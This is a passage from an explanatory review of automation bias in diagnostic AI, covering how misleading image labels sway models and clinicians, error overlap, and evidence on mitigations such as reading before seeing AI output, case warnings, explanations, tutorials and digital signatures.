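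The average covers all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. But as in Dratsch's experiment, part of the gap is the benefit of correct advice. The cases also had no images for the physicians to check the advice against.

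A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw accuracy ratings for the advice, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). At least part of the loss from wrong advice therefore seems avoidable, although the trial could not measure the size of that loss because no group received error-free advice.

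### Triage

A triage tool can affect a patient before any clinician has looked at the scan. Suppose a vision-language model reads each new scan along with its record, and the label "AI-preprocessed" makes it give less weight to the image. It might then leave an urgent scan unflagged. The radiologist would see no wrong suggestion to reject, and the scan would wait in its usual place in the queue.

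Chiu and colleagues didn't test triage, but a trial that Sánchez reviews gives an idea of how much time triage software could save. Four stroke centres introduced software that detects a blocked artery in the brain and alerts the team through a group message. Among 243 treated patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner. Part of the gain may have come from the messaging, and the trial wasn't large enough to show whether patients recovered better. A patient whose alert failed might lose a similar amount of time.

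When the radiologist does open the scan, the missing flag may also reassure them, as it seems to have reassured the screening readers in Taib's experiment. AuntMinnie reports that those readers spent 25 seconds on mammograms without marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Some of that difference is time spent checking the marks.

Individual clinicians would struggle to notice a systematic fault in triage. In an example Sánchez gives from outside imaging, hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model for predicting sepsis before anyone evaluated it independently. In a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Similarly, a radiologist who finds one urgent scan low in the queue can't tell that the tool is delaying every scan from the same clinic.

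A label couldn't affect a triage tool that uses only the image, but signs of the hospital in the image could, like those that Zech's classifiers picked up.

### Insurance claims

Chiu's test is closest to an authenticity check in an insurance claim, where a model would also have to decide whether an image is real. Chiu and colleagues point out that a wrong verdict could delay a genuine claim or lead an insurer to pay for a forged scan. Two of the researchers work for Optum AI, part of the health insurance group UnitedHealth, though it didn't fund the study.

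The paper cites a 2026 system that uses vision-language models to process claim documents, but reading documents is a different task from judging whether a scan is authentic. Its audit used neither real claims nor human reviewers, so it can't show how often a reviewer would overrule the model.

A claims reviewer may be less able than a radiologist to catch the model's error. The reviewer may have no training in reading scans and may see little besides the record and the model's verdict. A record that contains the false label will seem to confirm that verdict.

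Human review also comes at a different point in this process. A radiologist who corrects a draft before signing it prevents the harm, but an investigator who correctly clears a genuine claim after six weeks can't undo the patient's wait.

### How many errors might pass through

Suppose a false AI-editing label makes a model wrong on 61 more of 100 genuine images, the average in Chiu's audit. When a mammogram grade was wrong, Dratsch's most experienced radiologists erred 54.5% of the time and the least experienced 80.2%. If clinicians erred as often when the model was wrong, they would err on 33 to 49 of those 61 images.

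That calculation counts some errors that would have happened without the label, because readers also make mistakes when the AI is right. The number of extra errors is:

extra model errors × (readers' error rate when the model is wrong − their error rate when it is right)

Dratsch's readers misgraded 17.7% to 20.3% of mammograms even when the suggestion was right. Subtracting those rates leaves about 22 extra errors for the most experienced readers and 37 for the least. Spitzer's radiologists repeated a wrong single diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time, which would give 15 to 19 errors before any subtraction.

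These numbers illustrate how the links combine, but they don't estimate what would happen in a hospital. Dratsch's readers graded suspicion of cancer, not whether an image was real. A radiologist who sees "fake" beside an ordinary-looking chest X-ray might dismiss the claim at once, or might find it hard to dismiss because nothing in an image proves that it is real.

The 61 points also come from a label that Chiu and colleagues designed as an extreme test, and they apply only to images that carry it falsely. If one genuine image in 10,000 carried the label, it would cause 61 extra model errors per million images, before anyone checked the results. None of the studies covered here measured how often this happens in practice, and that frequency affects the total harm as much as clinicians' behaviour does.

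### When the label misleads both the model and the clinician

The calculation assumes that clinicians respond only to the model's output. If they also see the label, it may make them doubt the image, just as it shifted the model's output.

Suppose a model and a clinician each misjudge 20% of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the same label misleads both on the same images, both could be wrong on as many as 20%. The share of images both misjudge is 4% + 16% × the correlation between their errors, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

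| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Model errors the clinician would catch | Cases where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 84% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |

The clinician is right 80% of the time in every row, so testing the clinician and the model separately would not reveal the problem. The agreement rate would make the weakest check look like the best. These figures assume that the clinician judges the image before seeing the model's verdict. If the clinician deferred to the verdict, the overlap would increase.

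A second reader, whether human or model, helps less if they see the same label. In the trial with accuracy ratings, three other language models produced the ratings. Physicians could use them to spot an error planted in one model's advice, but if a misleading line in the record had caused the error, all three models might have made it too.

Using the same AI system can also make readers agree more with each other. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a measure of agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the AI. They may have agreed more only because they were all right more often. Most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 cases, and they were right in 76 of them. This shows that readers can overrule a faulty tool, but the 86 cases exclude any in which most of the radiologists accepted the AI's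 error.

None of the experiments described here tested models and clinicians on the same labelled images, so the correlation between their errors is unknown. If labels hardly affect clinicians, the correlation could be close to zero.

### Why the shift might not carry over

Clinicians often don't adopt a model's answers even when those answers are right. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the model's correct answers had so little effect on the physicians' answers, many of its errors might not affect them either. But the Pakistani trial shows that wrong advice can still do damage, so good and bad advice may not influence clinicians equally.

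Experience with false alarms can also make clinicians sceptical of a tool. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists who used such a tool in routine work. Neuroradiologists were more likely than their colleagues to say that the time spent reviewing false positives outweighed the tool's benefits, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Radiologists who feel this way might quickly dismiss a "synthetic" warning, whether or not it is correct.

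In many hospitals, the clinician may never see the field that changed the model's output. This would keep the clinician's judgment independent of the label, so the overlap in the table above would be smaller, but it would also hide the reason for the model's mistake. A radiologist who could see that the output "probably synthetic" was based on the label "AI-preprocessed" might discount it. A radiologist who sees only the output has to guess what it was based on.

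Radiologists who know why a label appears could ignore it even when it misleads a model. If one scanner in a department adds "AI-preprocessed" to every study because its software reduces noise, the radiologists there will soon learn to disregard the label, and they would have good reason to reject a model's conclusion that was based on it. A radiologist at another hospital, or a reviewer at an insurance company, may receive the same scan without knowing what the label means.

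## Changes to display, reading order and labelling that might reduce the effect

Radiologists who know what a label means are less likely to be misled by it. Hospitals and software makers can also try to reduce this risk by hiding the AI's output until the reader has formed an opinion, adding explanations or warnings to it, teaching readers about its weaknesses, or making an image's origin easier to verify.

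A good change should help clinicians reject more of AI's wrong suggestions without rejecting more of its right ones. If they reject more of both, patients may be no better off. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment already gave AI predictions too little weight.

### Reading the image first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two reading orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. One group saw the AI's predictions from the start. The other group recorded provisional answers first, then saw the predictions and could revise their answers.

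The radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's predictions agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised an answer after seeing the predictions, and they found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Reading first seems to have anchored them on their own answers instead of the AI's.

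Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the clinicians or the AI are more accurate. The AI was more accurate in this experiment, so the group that saw its predictions from the start should have gained by agreeing with it more. The group gained only slightly, because it also followed more of the AI's mistakes.

The answer form may explain part of the difference. Every answer was set to "no" by default, and only about 7% of the findings were present. A red triangle marked each finding that the AI considered likely. Readers who saw the triangles from the start may have used them as reminders to consider findings they would otherwise have left at "no". The images were also unusually hard, because Fogliato and colleagues favoured those on which earlier experts had disagreed. The reading order made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life.

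Experiments with lay people have had mixed results. In Fogliato and colleagues' review, one team found that answering before seeing the advice made people rely less on wrong advice, another found that it slightly improved predictions, and a third found no difference.

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how readers use AI output after first reading a scan alone. Twenty Dutch radiologists and trainees assessed seven CT scans for lung nodules, first alone and then with AI. They changed their follow-up advice in 12 of 140 assessments. Seven of those changes corrected wrong advice, and one made right advice wrong. But all seven patients had lung cancer, so an AI that pushed readers towards earlier follow-up could do little harm. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's output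 from the start.

Having radiologists read the images before seeing the AI result works only if the software hides all AI output until they have finished. In PRAIM, the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists saw the "normal" tags in the worklist before opening the images. The viewer also had a tab showing only the tagged examinations, so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another. Triage software that reorders the queue creates a similar problem.

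### The cost in time

The extra step did not noticeably slow Fogliato's radiologists, perhaps because they changed so few answers. It may slow CT reading, since a radiologist who has finished reading a scan has to go back through it to check the AI's marks.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of lung nodule detection on CT. Compared with unaided reading, showing AI marks after the radiologist's own reading added an average of 78 seconds per case (95% interval from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added). Showing the marks alongside the images saved an average of 11 seconds, but that interval extends about eight minutes in each direction, which is too wide to establish whether this display saves time.

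Direct comparisons suggest a small trade-off between performance and speed. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review that includes two such comparisons, found that sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher when radiologists read the images before seeing the AI output than when they saw both together. But it describes simultaneous display as more practical because radiologists have full schedules. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes simultaneous display as faster, with minimally poorer performance in several studies.

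Faster reading may mean that readers are searching less. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time for two readings of a mammogram from 21 to 13 seconds, which would save about 22 hours over 10,000 examinations. But sensitivity fell by 7% while specificity rose by 28%. Readers may have relied on the AI to clear scans, or they may have wanted more evidence before flagging one.

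### Why legal risk could favour agreement

The order of reading may also affect who is blamed for a mistake. In March 2026, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Health* with 282 mock jurors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the invented case. A patient with signs of a stroke had a CT scan, which the AI correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist reported no brain bleed, and a clot-dissolving drug then worsened the bleed and caused permanent brain damage.

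In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the AI's feedback, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the jurors who read the first version, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) for the second. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33. (One paragraph of AJMC's article reverses the direction, but its counts and headline agree that reading twice helped the radiologist.)

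Jurors may have seen the radiologist as more careful for reading the scan independently, even though the second reading gave the radiologist an extra chance to catch the bleed. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI, but that doesn't fit this case because the radiologist had rejected the AI's correct warning.

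These results suggest how liability could push radiologists to accept a flag they doubt. A radiologist who considers a missed bleed 19 times as bad as a false alarm has reason to report a possible bleed whenever its probability exceeds 5%. If the radiologist weighed only the legal risk of a miss, and that risk rose in proportion to the share of jurors siding with the patient, a miss would count 41% more after dismissing the flag on a single reading than after two. The threshold for reporting a bleed would then fall from 5% to 3.6%. A miss also harms the patient, so the legal effect would be smaller in practice, but it would still favour accepting the flag.

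When the AI finds nothing, the incentive reverses. AJMC reports earlier research in which jurors blamed a radiologist less for a wrong interpretation if the AI had made the same mistake. A radiologist with a slight suspicion could therefore reduce their legal risk by agreeing with the AI's negative result. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* covers older experiments on precision medicine in which Tobia and colleagues also found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to the use of AI.

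Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong might weaken the pressure on radiologists to agree with it. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that people in the team's other experiments were more sympathetic to radiologists when they knew the AI's error rate. That would help a radiologist who had good reason to reject a flag from a system that often raises false alarms.

The mock jurors read a short case online and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses. The experiment didn't test a case in which the AI missed the bleed, and it measured blame rather than diagnostic accuracy. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Michael Bruno, one of the researchers, calls legal risk a potential barrier to investment in AI and to the quality of care.

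A radiologist would need a record of their first reading to benefit legally from reading the image before seeing the AI's result. The same record could hurt them if they had noted an abnormality and then dismissed it because the AI found nothing. Hospitals would need to decide how to store first readings before asking radiologists to make them.

### Explanations

An explanation should help readers separate correct AI suggestions from incorrect ones. If an AI reports a fracture but a heatmap shows that it responded mainly to an area away from the bone, the reader has a reason to doubt the finding. This works only if heatmaps look wrong more often when the diagnosis is wrong.

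*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) found that readers can agree with a diagnosis but still think the heatmap looks wrong. Twelve British radiographers with extra training in writing reports each viewed 18 X-ray examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder. They saw the images, then a heatmap for each image, then the AI's verdict on whether the examination showed an abnormality.

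The radiographers' majority opinion matched the AI's verdict in 26 of the 30 examinations. But in the 144 cases where they saw an abnormality, the heatmap fully matched its location in only 32, partly matched it in 46 and missed it completely in 66. A reader who dismissed every verdict with a misplaced heatmap would have rejected many verdicts that the group considered right. The radiographers' consensus was the reference standard, so the experiment can't establish how often they or the AI were correct.

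Readers trusted the AI more when the heatmap matched their own opinion. This doesn't help a reader who has made a mistake, because someone who trusts the AI only when it agrees with them gains confidence but little accuracy.

The radiographers said they would change their diagnosis in only two of 216 cases, and might change it in another 35. This is weak evidence that they resisted the AI, because they fully agreed with its verdict in 147 of those cases and had little reason to change their diagnosis. The two definite changes came from at most 69 cases with some disagreement. The radiographers were also only stating what they would do, and had already committed to an answer before seeing the heatmap.

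Ewals and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation. Half of their radiologists saw a description of each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location beside the AI's estimate of whether it was cancerous. Two expert radiologists wrote these descriptions, but the participants thought the AI had generated them. The descriptions could therefore help a reader check the nodule, but did not show how the model reached its estimate.

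Trust fell among the radiologists who saw the descriptions. Some had noticed that the AI gave similar-looking nodules different chances of being cancerous. Ewals and colleagues point out that lower trust may have been appropriate, because the model could perform inconsistently. But these radiologists changed their assessments about as often as those who saw no descriptions. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

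Explanations can also make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. Gaube's arrows improved diagnoses only in an experiment without wrong advice, and explanations barely helped clinicians working with a systematically biased model. An experiment needs both right and wrong advice to show whether explanations make readers more discerning or just more willing to agree.

### Setting expectations

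A tutorial could reduce automation bias by teaching readers which mistakes to expect. Ewals and colleagues gave all their radiologists a tutorial with three CT scans that illustrated obvious cancers, false marks and missed nodules. Half of them also answered questions and received feedback on their answers.

After a tutorial, average scores on an 11-question test of what the AI could and couldn't do rose from 5.7 to 8.6. The tutorial with questions didn't work significantly better than the plain one, and neither changed trust significantly. The type of tutorial also made no clear difference to how often radiologists revised their assessments. Because everyone received a tutorial, the experiment can't show whether having one changes reliance on AI.

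Using the system didn't improve the radiologists' knowledge any further, although seven scans is very little experience. This is a reason to teach readers about known faults before they start, since a few cases may not reveal them. But a tutorial can't cover a fault that nobody has found. A department might teach its staff that the AI often marks blood vessels by mistake, without knowing that it also responds to a line in the patient record.

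### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

Readers can't tell from an overall error rate which suggestions to doubt. A warning on each case where the software is uncertain could help them, provided the software is wrong more often in those cases.

The wording of such warnings matters. In Ewals's experiment, the display showed low, medium or high confidence beside each nodule. "High confidence" that a nodule was cancerous meant a 38% probability of cancer, while "high confidence" that it was benign meant a probability above 99% that it was benign. The radiologists could see the percentages, but someone who looked only at the word "high" could easily overestimate the chance of cancer. Fogliato and colleagues had to tell their participants that the AI's confidence scores might not match real frequencies.

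A study from the December 2026 RSNA conference tested warnings in mammography. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a display with three zones. One marks positive AI results as reliable, another marks negative results as reliable, and the third carries an instruction for radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

| | Unaided reading | Standard AI | AI with reliability zones |
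|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Share of negative readings that were correct | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(Hall's summary gives the sensitivity with zones as 93%, while the article gives 95%.)

The comparison with unaided reading indicates that the researchers tested radiologists and not just the model, but Hall doesn't give the number of readers or mammograms. The three sensitivities match 37, 44 and 57 detections out of 60, so the experiment may have been small. The set of mammograms must have contained an unusually large share of cancers, since a third of the unaided readers' negative results were wrong.

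The gain is so large that it is unclear how the zones produced it. If radiologists detected 61.7% of cancers in the uncertain zone, as they did unaided, and every cancer elsewhere, at most about 13% of the cancers could have been in that zone. If more were, the warning must have made radiologists search harder or call more mammograms suspicious. Specificity did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but a small experiment could easily miss a rise in false alarms.

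Hall's article also doesn't report results separately for the cases in which the AI was wrong. Those results would show whether the warnings reduced automation bias or whether radiologists mainly benefited from knowing which correct results to trust. Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger reader studies are still needed.

The trial of ChatGPT's advice, though outside imaging, provides better evidence that readers can use such warnings. Physicians scored higher when accuracy ratings appeared beside the advice. The advice contained errors in half of the cases, so they had many chances to benefit from a warning.

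Hospitals could also use the uncertainty of the AI's prediction to decide whether a radiologist needs to read an image. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a Dutch study of more than 40,000 past examinations, in which this approach would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates. Radiologists would still have read the 61.9% of examinations for which the AI's prediction was uncertain.

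The AI's uncertainty did carry useful information. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of cancers from other cases, it scored 0.96 when certain and 0.87 when uncertain, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening*. (The article also gives a cancer detection rate of 6.6%, which almost certainly means 6.6 per 1,000 women.)

Because the study used past examinations, it couldn't test how radiologists would behave if they knew the AI had been uncertain about every scan they read. They might look more carefully or assume that these scans were more likely to show cancer. The strategy also removes the reader who could catch an error when the AI is confident but wrong.

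### Signatures, watermarks and clearer labels

A digital signature can help a reader check whether a scan is authentic, which changes to the AI's output can't do. Software on the scanner calculates a short code from the image data and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the data have changed, even by one pixel. The DICOM standard supports signatures on selected parts of a file, so a hospital can correct a misspelt name without invalidating the signature on the image.

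A valid signature shows which system signed the data and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they were genuine when signed. If an attacker alters a scan on its way from the scanner to the archive, and the archive then signs it, the altered scan will carry a valid signature. Signing on the scanner would prevent this, unless the attacker controls the scanner too.

Ordinary processing, such as compression or noise reduction, can also break an image's signature because it changes the pixels. The processing software then has to sign the new version and link it to the original, so that a reader can trace the scan back to the patient.

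A watermark is a pattern hidden in an image. Unlike metadata, it can remain when someone copies the image into a new file. Companies that make image generators can watermark everything their generators produce, but a forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a scan is real. Watermarking patients' scans is less attractive because it means changing diagnostic images.

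Even an accurate signal can cause readers to reject real scans. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 scans from elsewhere, ten of them fake. All the fakes lack a valid signature, but so do 5% of the real scans, because some clinics use old equipment or send compressed copies. About 510 scans will lack a valid signature, and only 2% of them will be fake.

A missing signature is useful evidence here, since it raises the chance that a scan is fake from 0.1% to 2%. Staff could call the clinics that sent the 510 unsigned scans and might catch all ten fakes. If they rejected all 510 instead, they would turn away about 500 real scans. Most of the burden would fall on patients from clinics with old equipment.

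Labels that describe processing present the same risk, as "AI-preprocessed" did for some of Chiu's models. A label such as "Acquired from patient; noise reduced by software" would state the origin and the processing separately. DICOM's synthetic-data flag and its code for processing equipment already provide much of the information viewing software would need to display such a label.

Clearer wording might help models too, although a model could still respond wrongly to the word "software". Chiu's repair method hides a misleading field from the model, but hiding it from the clinician would be a mistake if it contained useful information, such as a warning that noise reduction can blur small details. The viewer could instead show the field after the clinician's first reading. None of the reader studies described here tested signatures, watermarks or different wordings with clinicians.

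### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

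AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices.

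Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but it doesn't limit how often clinicians may follow wrong suggestions or require them to read an image before seeing the AI's output. A manufacturer might try to satisfy it with a tutorial and a warning in the manual. Ewals's results suggest that this could improve radiologists' knowledge of a system, but don't show that it would change how often they follow its mistakes.

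### Which measures have the strongest evidence

This ranking reflects how well experiments support each measure as a way to stop clinicians following wrong AI output or misleading labels.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence with clinicians | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading before seeing AI output | Veterinary radiologists followed fewer wrong suggestions | They also followed fewer right ones |
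| 2 | Warnings about individual cases | Physicians scored higher on written cases; early results in mammography are promising | No separate results for images on which the AI was wrong |
| 3 | Explanations | Several experiments, with little or no protection from wrong advice | They can be persuasive without being reliable |
| 4 | Tutorials | Radiologists understood the AI better | No comparison with radiologists who had no tutorial |
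| 5 | Signatures, watermarks and clearer labels | No reader tests | Readers may reject real scans that lack a signature or carry a processing label |

Reading first and case warnings could work well together. The radiologist would record an opinion, then see the AI's suggestion with an indication of how reliable it is for that case. The main weakness of reading first is that radiologists may keep a wrong opinion after seeing a correct suggestion, and the indication might encourage them to reconsider when the AI is probably right. A trial could randomly assign readers to reading first, case warnings, both or neither, and report the results separately for right and wrong suggestions.

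Signatures rank last only because nobody has tested their effect on readers. A hospital may still have good reason to use them, because software can check whether signed pixels have changed without relying on a clinician's judgment. The hospital would need to tell staff what to do with an unsigned scan, such as calling the clinic that sent it before delaying the patient's care.
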